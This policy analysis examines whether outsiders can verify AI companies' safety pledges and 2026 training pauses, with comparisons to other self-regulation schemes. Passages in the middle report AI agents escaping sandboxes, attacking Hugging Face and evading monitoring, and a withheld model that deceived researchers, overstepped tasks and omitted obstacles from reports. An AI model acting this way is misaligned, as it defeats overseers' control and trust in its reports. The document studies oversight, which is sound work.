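| Gemini 2.5 Pro, safety report | No report | 22 days | Late; arguably a breach |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside testers | No explanation | About 5 months | Probable breach until then |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, new evaluation | A large jump in scores | 7 days, if it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Disputed |
| GPT-4.1, system card | No card | OpenAI planned none | Probably outside the promise |
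| xAI's final framework | No release involved; the date passed | 102 days | Missed its own target |
| Grok 4, safety report | No report | 42 days | Probable breach until then |
| Grok Code Fast 1, honesty limit | A score above the limit, in xAI's own card | No correction reported | Clear breach |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | The new text | Not applicable | Open revision |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | The new text | Not applicable | Open revision |

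Anyone who looked could see immediately that documents were missing. The overdue reports and framework arrived three to fifteen weeks late, after many people had already used the models. Researchers can still learn from a safety report published after launch, but it comes too late for customers to consider before they start using the model or for critics to object beforehand.

It is unclear how much the publicity helped. Google published its card a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, but had already promised one. xAI published its framework and the Grok 4 card on the same day, after months of criticism. But the EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI mentions EU customers in the card, so the law may have mattered more than the press.

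On the public evidence, these companies faced very minor consequences for releasing a model first and documenting it later. The reports on these cases describe bad publicity and a critical letter, but no fine, cancelled contract or forced withdrawal of a model. The companies may have suffered in ways that outsiders can't see, for example if a large customer chose another supplier.

The table can't show how often companies break their promises, because it contains only detected cases, all of which left a public trace. None involves poor protection of model weights, a dangerous model used only inside a company, or safety test results that a company misreported. Such breaches might be rare, or they might be common but well hidden, and the table would look the same either way.

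Detecting a breach also depends on how a company words its promises and how closely people watch the company. AI Lab Watch could identify xAI's breach because xAI had set a numerical limit and published its score. A company with no limit would have had none to break, and one that kept its score private would probably have escaped notice. Companies also receive uneven attention. xAI's missed deadline for its final version made the news, although METR had listed seven other Seoul signatories with no framework. Ranking companies by their number of known breaches would therefore favour those that promised nothing anyone could check over those that made specific commitments.

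## Pauses and withheld releases: what outsiders could confirm

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023), the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute explained that the pause didn't cover other AI research or products already on the market, and that only a very small number of developers could train the models it did cover.

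The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause but gave no method for verifying it. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't act quickly. The limit was also vague, because the letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the institute's explanation referred to "larger" models. A smaller model can be more powerful, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size.

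The developers didn't pause. The Guardian (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" between companies and said he had never expected the letter to stop them. Outsiders couldn't have learned this from product launches, because no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in those six months, much as if there had been a real pause. The best evidence came from the developers' own statements. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next major model. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Outsiders couldn't check whether that was true, but if it was, OpenAI had its own reasons for doing part of what the letter asked.

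The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what happened instead of a pause, including hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the EU's AI law. The letter may have contributed to these political results, but they didn't slow any training run.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

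Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work. Each acted alone, after security incidents involving its own models.

| What stopped | What carried on | Dates | Ended? | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks after the July incident; announced 18 August | Yes | None reported |
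| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | On hold on 18 August | Yes, on 28 August | None reported |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Unclear from the wording | From 20 or 25 September | Yes, on 1 October | None reported |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly internal use | Shelved in late September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | The October launch didn't happen |
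| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks; disclosed 31 August | Unclear | None reported |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said it had used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The pause was apparently over by then, and OpenAI gave no start or end date, so outsiders could not have checked whether the company was keeping to it.

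The pause also covered only part of OpenAI's training. It applied to models "intended for deployment", which excludes models trained purely for research, and only OpenAI knows what it intends. Fortune (2026) described it as a pause in "some aspects" of training. The largest run stayed on hold for longer, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted ten days after the announcement. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point and gave no date for restarting them.

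The closest thing to outside confirmation concerns a different decision, the delay of Astra's release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of this plan (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This confirms what OpenAI told the government, but it isn't an inspection of a training cluster. Astra also had no public release date, so outsiders couldn't measure the delay against an earlier plan. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack couldn't confirm the pause either, because the period it covered ended on 13 July, before the pause began.

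OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes the pause as covering training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models. OpenAI's wording was "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", where inference means running a model. It's unclear whether "with tool-use" limits all three activities or only the last. If it limits all three, OpenAI could have continued training models that used no tools while keeping to its stated pause.

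Accounts also differ on when this pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure on 25 September. But ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which would mean it began on 20 September. OpenAI may have counted from the day it stopped the affected run, and stopped the other runs later. The wider pause could have lasted 11 days or only six.

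OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 23 October, it announced that it had resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The announcement came 22 days after the restart, a delay at least twice as long as the pause.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI used the pause to improve its security. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. Separately, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings. Readers had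 to take OpenAI's word that it had paused and that it was safe to resume.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to confirm, at least in part. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned an October launch. According to that report, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Outsiders could confirm that the model did not launch in October, but they could not judge the reason without access to the tests.

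GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared the same day. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as reporting that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, however, so GPT-6.2 could still be much better than GPT-6.1. To find out, an outsider would need to test both models and know whether GPT-6.2 is a repaired GPT-6.1 or a separate model.

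Anthropic's restraint was narrower than OpenAI's. In mid-August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model practises them. The two statements are compatible because a model can keep training in some environments while others are closed. Halting the evaluations reduced the chance of another break-in, but it also interrupted one source of evidence for anyone monitoring what the models could do.

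### Offers to slow down together

Companies argue that pausing alone achieves little if their rivals continue, and Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim, and both companies have since begun to let evaluators in. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow development, however. A slowdown depends on coordination across the industry and between countries, which no company can achieve alone.

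A company that offers to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same doesn't risk falling behind, but the offer means little until the companies agree on what counts as verification. Until then, any of them can decide that the condition hasn't been met and carry on, and no outsider can accuse it of breaking its word. Two companies could both make the offer in good faith and both keep training for years. To avoid that, they would have to agree in advance on what evidence each would accept, and stop on the same day.

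METR could act as a go-between, since it has access at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It would only need to tell each company whether the other had paused, without revealing how either trains its models. METR currently keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff, so both companies would have to authorise even that message.

Any agreement would also need to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides whether those conditions have been met. Altman explained the August pause by saying, in remarks quoted by SmarterX, that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The trigger was therefore OpenAI's own judgment of its models.

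Companies would first have to agree on what "pace" means for Amodei's second step. If they limit training compute, a company with better methods can keep improving its models at the old rate. If they limit the time between releases, a company can train as fast as it likes and save up the results. A limit on test scores is closer to what people worry about, but a company usually learns a model's score only after training it.

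A pause that ends after a fixed period, such as the six months in the 2023 letter, is easy to check but can run out before anyone has solved the problem. A pause that ends on a condition, such as OpenAI being "confident", avoids this, but the company can declare the condition met at any time. A workable version might start a pause when an agent reaches the internet without permission and end it when a named evaluator has tried to reproduce the escape and failed.

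Governments could be the judge, as the 2023 letter assumed, but the current US government is unlikely to take on that role. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", SmarterX reports. Employees can't commit their employers to a slowdown, so a monitor can't use the letter to hold a company to one. The companies would still have to adopt terms for what triggers a slowdown, when it ends and who judges. The signatories may be more useful as witnesses, since some would probably know if their company trained a model during a pause.

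### Two promises about one model

Suppose a company promises not to release a model to the public before 1 March and not to train it during the first two weeks of January. Both promises are specific and dated, but outsiders would need very different kinds of evidence to check them.

| Evidence | Early release | Training during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Product pages and customers | Would expose an ordinary launch within hours | No help |
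| Tests of the company's online services | Might expose a launch under another name | Can't show when training took place |
| Images of data centres | No help | Show capacity, but not which model is using it |
| Staff who speak out | Rarely needed | Could expose a breach |
| Records of all computing jobs | Rarely needed | Could expose a breach if they are complete and an outsider can see them |

A broken release promise would be hard to hide, because a launch is only useful to the company if customers hear about it. The main loophole is the word "public". Before OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, people could use it on a public marketplace under the name Quasar, and a company could argue that such a preview isn't a public release. It could say the same about giving the model to a few hundred selected customers. The promise should therefore state who may use the model before 1 March and whether anonymous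 previews count as releases.

To check the training promise, an evaluator could first take a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the model's weights. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. At the end of the two weeks, the evaluator could confirm that training resumed from the same file. This would catch a company that openly kept training, but not one that secretly trained a copy and showed the evaluator the old file.

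The evaluator would therefore also have to account for the company's chips, and small gaps in the records matter. Take an illustrative company with 500,000 chips, each completing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If its records don't explain what 2% of the chips did for two weeks, the missing computing comes to:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 1,209,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a third of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and more than enough for a useful amount of extra training on an existing model.

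Some of the necessary records already exist. OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with access to the monitoring logs could look for activity during a pause. OpenAI has also asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training. But OpenAI designed its monitoring to catch misbehaving models, and a company could hide a run from an evaluator by leaving it out of the logs.

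The promise would also need to define training. In reinforcement learning, a company could let the model keep attempting tasks during a two-week pause, store the attempts and use them to adjust the weights afterwards, losing much less than two weeks of progress. The two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August applied only to training. OpenAI reported that it had also stopped running frontier models with code execution or internet-connected tools in its research clusters, but it restored limited code execution fairly quickly, which may have allowed a model to keep attempting tasks. The September wording closed most of this gap by including inference with tools.

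A promise not to release a model is the easier one to check, but it covers less of the danger that prompted these pauses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the September escape happened during training. Both incidents could have happened at a company that kept this promise.

### How much silence is worth

The absence of reported breaches gives a monitor some reassurance, but how much depends on how likely someone was to notice a breach. In a hypothetical example, companies break 100 of 1,000 promises, and nobody reports a breach that didn't happen. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any company's honesty.

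Suppose companies make 1,000 promises and break 100 of them. If outsiders detect 90% of the breaches, they miss ten and hear nothing about those ten or the 900 promises that were kept. The chance that a promise with no detected breach was in fact broken is then 10 ÷ 910, or about 1.1%, compared with 10% for all promises. If outsiders detect only 10% of the breaches, they miss 90, and the chance is 90 ÷ 990, or about 9.1%, so finding no breach hardly changes the monitor's estimate.

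For a starting chance of breach *p* and a detection rate *d*, the general formula is:

chance of breach after silence = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Chance of breach before | 10% of breaches detected | 50% detected | 90% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

Someone who trusts the company and someone who doesn't will start from different rows. If detection is good, silence lowers both to a fairly low figure. If detection is poor, they remain about as far apart as they began, which may be why arguments about whether a company really paused tend not to be resolved.

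A promise not to launch a model probably belongs near the right-hand column, while a promise not to train one belongs much further left unless outsiders have access to the company's records. OpenAI's restart in October suggests that outsiders are poor at noticing when training starts. The company, one of the most closely watched in AI, resumed its most important training on 1 October and announced it more than three weeks later, apparently without anyone outside reporting it first. This is only one case, though, and the restart broke no promise, so staff had less reason to leak it than they would a forbidden run.

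More sources help only if they can fail independently. Suppose a monitor initially puts the chance of a breach at 10% and relies on three sources, each with a 30% chance of catching one. If the sources are independent, all three would miss a breach 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so hearing nothing from them lowers the monitor's estimate to 3.7%. If all three are news sites that repeat the company's own announcement, they amount to a single source, and hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to 7.2%.

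Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce would therefore be silent about such a model whether or not it had found a problem, so its silence is not evidence either way. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance of a problem should still think so.

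## Theory and the record of self-regulation in other industries

Better detection changes a developer's behaviour only if getting caught costs it something. In the simplest economic model, a company that cares only about its own interests keeps a promise when:

chance of detection × loss if detected ≥ gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a company would gain 10 units by breaking a promise and lose 20 if outsiders found out. If outsiders would detect the breach 90% of the time, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is more than the gain, so the company does better by keeping its promise. At a 10% detection rate, the expected loss is only 2, so the company does better by breaking it. The expected loss equals the gain at a detection rate of 50%, which is the gain divided by the loss.

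Verification raises the chance that a company is caught breaking a commitment, and enforcement raises its loss if caught. If the company gains 10 by breaking the commitment and has a 10% chance of being caught, the loss would have to reach 100 to deter it. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter it. The missing safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 fit that pattern, since anyone could see they were missing but the visible consequences were minor.

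The model leaves out a lot. Staff may keep a promise because they believe in it, and a company may want the promised test for its own purposes and so gain nothing by skipping it. Nobody can measure the gain or the loss precisely, but the condition still helps identify which of the three quantities a proposal would change.

### Rivals, false accusations and companies that never promised

When rivals agree to hold back together, they can supply the penalty themselves. Suppose two developers each value their agreement at 3 a month, and either would abandon it on catching the other cheating. A cheat gains 10 once but risks losing 3 in every later month. If it values each month at 90% of the one before, those future losses add up to:

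3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 27

The expected loss is about 24, well above the gain, when the chance of detection is 90%, and 2.7 when it is 10%. Rivals can therefore punish a breach in place of a court, but they still need someone to detect it.

Whether the threat works also depends on how much the cheat cares about the future. If it values each month only half as much as the one before, the future losses add up to 3, too little to deter it even if its rival is certain to find out. A developer might think this way if it were running out of money, or if it expected its next model to put it so far ahead that retaliation would come too late.

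Mistaken accusations weaken the incentive because a company that keeps its word may get punished anyway. The condition then becomes:

(chance of detecting a breach − chance of a false accusation) × loss ≥ gain

With 90% detection and a 45% chance of a false accusation, the left side is 0.45 × 20 = 9. A company therefore gains by breaking its promise, even though outsiders catch nine breaches in ten. In a repeated agreement, false accusations can also end cooperation between honest companies. If there is a 5% chance of a false accusation each month, and the first one ends the agreement, the agreement has a 46% chance of collapsing within a year even if nobody cheats. The companies could wait for a second source before they react, or suspend the agreement for a month instead of ending it, but both precautions also make it easier for a company to cheat.

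Companies outside the agreement raise the gain from breaking it. If an outsider wins customers while the signatories hold back, a signatory's gain from cheating might rise from 10 to 16, which would raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 50% to 80%. If the gain rose above 20, even certain detection would not be enough. OpenAI's clause on rivals and Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause pledge both reflect this pressure.

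A company that hasn't signed a pledge can also enjoy its benefits, such as a calmer public, without following it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, called free riding, and two that arise among members. Poor performers may join a programme to deflect criticism (adverse selection), and members may make less effort once they belong (moral hazard).

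### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry is a good test of self-regulation because outsiders could measure what its companies did. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and other accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

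*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members of Responsible Care reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants above a certain size must report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

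King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a simple total in pounds would have counted food colouring the same as a chemical weapon. A pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and classed it as dirty if it emitted more than predicted and clean if it emitted less. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

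The companies that joined in 1990 were larger and better known than the others. They were also dirtier than expected for their size and branch, and tended to work in dirtier branches. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but the companies with the worst problems may also have joined because they had the most to learn from the programme.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the typical spread in companies' yearly changes. Absolute emissions showed a similar pattern. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members' rose by about two. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the programme would have looked successful if judged by members' progress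 alone.

King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have improved non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, membership protected companies from pressure that would have made them improve.

The study is stronger evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the slowdown in relative performance was no longer significant. That test is weak, however, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The emissions data also leave out some of what the codes cover, such as preparation for accidents. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001, which adjust for the kind of company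 that chooses to join, are stronger evidence of harm. In those estimates, toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants.

### When outside pressure made a difference

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked having its plant shut down. The nuclear industry also had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and electricity regulation limited competition between them, so an operator had less to gain from skimping on safety. King and Lenox hypothesize that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough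 to judge each company.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that organisations with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves. These are the organisations whose self-regulation the public most needs to work. Short and Toffel consider self-regulation a useful way to draw on an organisation's own sense of obligation, but not a substitute for enforcement.

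Outside certification helps only if someone keeps checking after a company is certified. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that were certified to ISO international management standards. Companies with the same certificate could behave quite differently, because each chose how fully to comply, depending partly on how closely its customers monitored it and what penalties it expected from them.

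King later came to a similar view. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. In a reply to the research quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The critical study may have helped to improve the programme, which is some encouragement to those who audit AI pledges.

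### The Landmine Monitor

The Landmine Monitor shows that a civil-society group can keep a useful record of governments' promises for decades. Its researchers report on the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines. The project serves the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and a sister coalition against cluster munitions, and it publishes detailed profiles of individual countries (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 2025).

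Many people can notice a breach of the ban on using mines. A mine may stay in the ground for decades, and in that time it may injure someone, a clearance team may dig it up, or a reporter may photograph it. Researchers still have to work out who laid it and when, which is difficult in a war where both sides use mines. Stockpiles are harder to check because a government can keep them in a closed military store.

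Compliance with the Mine Ban Treaty was good for a long time. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) describes only a small number of known or alleged breaches by member states since the treaty took effect in 1999. This doesn't show how many breaches the Monitor prevented. Governments that had little use for mines were probably the most willing to join, and two of the heaviest users, Russia and Myanmar, never joined.

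The treaty uses both law and publicity to press its members to comply. Its obligations are binding, and campaigners can raise alleged breaches at members' official meetings. The United Nations' *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) also lists a Committee on Cooperative Compliance, made up of Belgium, Cambodia, Germany and Peru, so there is a formal place to take the evidence campaigners publish. A breach brings no automatic penalty, though, and much depends on how much a government values its reputation.

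That pressure was too weak once some governments saw more reason to want mines. By June 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had withdrawn, leaving 162 members, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). Landmine Monitor (2025) quotes its editor for ban policy as saying that the five had renounced their obligations "in a matter of months". All five border Russia. Their decisions were visible to the Monitor's researchers, so the most likely explanation is that these governments saw more to gain from having mines than before, not that monitoring had got worse.

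Ukraine stayed in the treaty, but Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) accuses it of committing grave breaches by using mines and of unlawfully trying to suspend its obligations in July 2025. Ukraine resembles an AI company that breaks its safety framework, while the five countries that left resemble one that rewrites its framework before doing what the old version prohibited.

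### The pause in recombinant DNA research

People who want AI developers to pause often cite the 1974 moratorium on some genetic experiments. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that it could turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT, and in July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments involving animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

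The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume under strict guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", even though many scientists had protested. Berg (2004) uses the same phrase in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

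Neither account describes any inspection of laboratories, and Berg was judging the success of his own appeal, so "no known breach" would be a safer description. Colleagues and students could have noticed a forbidden experiment. A scientist would also have wanted to publish the result to get credit for it, and publication would have raised awkward questions about when the work was done, though someone could have run an experiment in October and claimed to have done it the following spring.

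Professional reputation was one source of pressure. Berg says the participants also had a reason to compromise because politicians might write the rules if scientists didn't. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of this research in the United States, could also withhold money. But the National Library of Medicine mentions that power in connection with the 1976 guidelines, so it isn't clear how much it influenced anyone during the moratorium.

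Scientists gave up little by waiting. The moratorium covered certain experiments for about seven months, and they knew that a conference would reconsider it. Some money was at stake, because Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. But the biotechnology industry hardly existed, and Genentech, one of its first companies, was not founded until 1976.

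According to Berg, scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The moratorium is therefore better evidence that researchers can agree to stop than that stopping prevented a disaster. Berg doubts that the same approach would work for later controversies, which he says often involve economic self-interest and deep ethical conflicts.

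### What rankings give campaigners

A monitor with no legal power depends on other people to use its findings. Kogen asked campaigners whether they used the findings of Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on their published policies about privacy and freedom of expression. Her paper *From Statistics to Stories* (2024) draws on a 2018 evaluation for which she interviewed 14 civil-society organisations, nine of them in the United States, as well as company representatives.

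The companies paid attention to the index. Fifteen of the 22 it covered at the time had discussed their preliminary results with its staff, and eight of the 12 corporate interviewees said they had changed what they disclosed in line with its recommendations. AI companies responded to the Stanford index in a similar way.

The campaigners valued the scores from Ranking Digital Rights, but many hardly used them. Five organisations already used the data as evidence of corporate misconduct, or expected to. One said it made their advice, or threats, to companies more credible. Seven others thought the index highly relevant but had made little use of it. Each edition contained more than 10,000 data points, and small organisations with overworked staff didn't know where to start. They wanted Ranking Digital Rights to pick out the "juiciest" findings and write the stories for them.

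Kogen thinks that no index team could write every story campaigns need, so campaigners should learn to use the data themselves. In Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022), she suggests starting with one question, such as whether a company tells users when its terms change, and comparing the scores. She argues that an index is most useful when journalists trust it, it contains something newsworthy, and different groups can adapt it to their own causes. AI Lab Watch's complaint about Grok Code Fast 1 had these qualities. It compared one published score with one published limit, and a journalist could check both in minutes.

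The study can't show that rankings changed how companies treated their users, because the reported changes were to disclosures and not necessarily to conduct. Ranking Digital Rights also hired Kogen for the evaluation and helped to draw up the list of organisations, and she didn't track news coverage. Kalkine Media's *2025 Ranking Digital Rights Index shows stagnation from Big Tech* (2025) reports that the first evaluation of the largest platforms in three years found companies stagnating and in some cases becoming less transparent.

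### How far the comparisons with AI hold

| Case | Could outsiders see a breach? | Actors | Gain from breaking the promise | Backing by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Emissions yes, management practices less so | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 companies | Saved the cost of cleaning up | Reporting of emissions, but not the codes |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Use of mines often, hidden stockpiles rarely | 162 states | Small in peacetime, possibly large in war | Binding treaty |
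| DNA moratorium | Partly, through colleagues and publications | Specialist laboratories | Scientific credit and some early commercial value | None for the moratorium itself |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Published policies yes, conduct rarely | 22 companies in 2018 | Usually small for a disclosure | None for the scores |
| Frontier AI pledges | Releases and missing documents yes, training and internal use rarely | Twenty Seoul signatories, with fewer at the frontier | Potentially very large | Little for the pledges themselves |

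Responsible Care is the closest match in design to the AI commitments, because the companies wrote the promises, assessed themselves and wanted to protect a shared reputation. But King and Lenox could find its weakness only because the law made members and non-members report the same types of emissions. Nobody has comparable figures for dangerous capabilities or the internal use of AI models, so a similar failure in AI could go unnoticed for longer. However, a few large AI developers are easier to watch than 1,500 chemical companies, and each would find it harder to conceal poor performance within an industry average.

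The nuclear industry is a better match for frontier AI in its small number of companies, but a poor one in how they compete. An AI developer that spends an extra month on safety might lose customers to a rival, which wasn't a risk for electricity companies. The nuclear institute was also backed by a regulator that could close a plant, which suggests that similar peer reviews in AI would be much less effective without that power.

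The Landmine Monitor's patient, country-by-country collection of evidence is a good model for tracking AI companies one by one. But landmines stay in the ground where someone can later find them, while a secretly trained model leaves no comparable physical evidence. AI companies can also abandon their commitments more easily. The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, whereas an AI company can publish a new safety framework and rely on it the same day.

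The DNA moratorium resembles an AI pause in that the people doing the work called for the halt, and only they fully understood the work. But a biologist had to publish a forbidden experiment to benefit from it, while a company can secretly use the model from a forbidden training run to write code or help build its successor. Far more money is also at stake than in 1974. The moratorium's supporters could at least name a date when everyone would meet to decide what happened next, and AI companies could easily do the same.

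Ranking Digital Rights is the most similar to the existing AI indices, because both grade documents that companies publish. Its experience is a reasonable guide to whether a poor score will lead a company to add a page about whistleblowers or name its cloud provider, but a much weaker guide to whether one will lead a company to pause training. A company that would gain 1 unit of benefit by keeping a policy secret may publish it if a bad headline would do 2 units of harm, but the same headline won't stop a training run worth 100 units.

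## When breaking a voluntary pledge has legal consequences

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may face legal consequences under consumer law, which may treat a false public promise as a misleading claim about a product. California goes further and requires large AI developers to follow their own safety policies.

### When a promise counts as deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. As Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains, the FTC has to show three things:

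1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material, meaning that it mattered to the consumer's decision.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek a fine if the company later violates an order settling the case. Facebook, for example, told users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. In 2012 it settled with the FTC without paying a fine, but accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

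The wording of most AI pledges makes even the first step difficult. The Dumfries House Principles, for instance, describe what developers and deployers "should" do. This is an opinion about the industry, and a customer can't learn from it what any particular company does. Words such as "robust" are also a problem, because the FTC can't easily prove that a company's controls weren't robust when neither the company nor its customers had a standard in mind.

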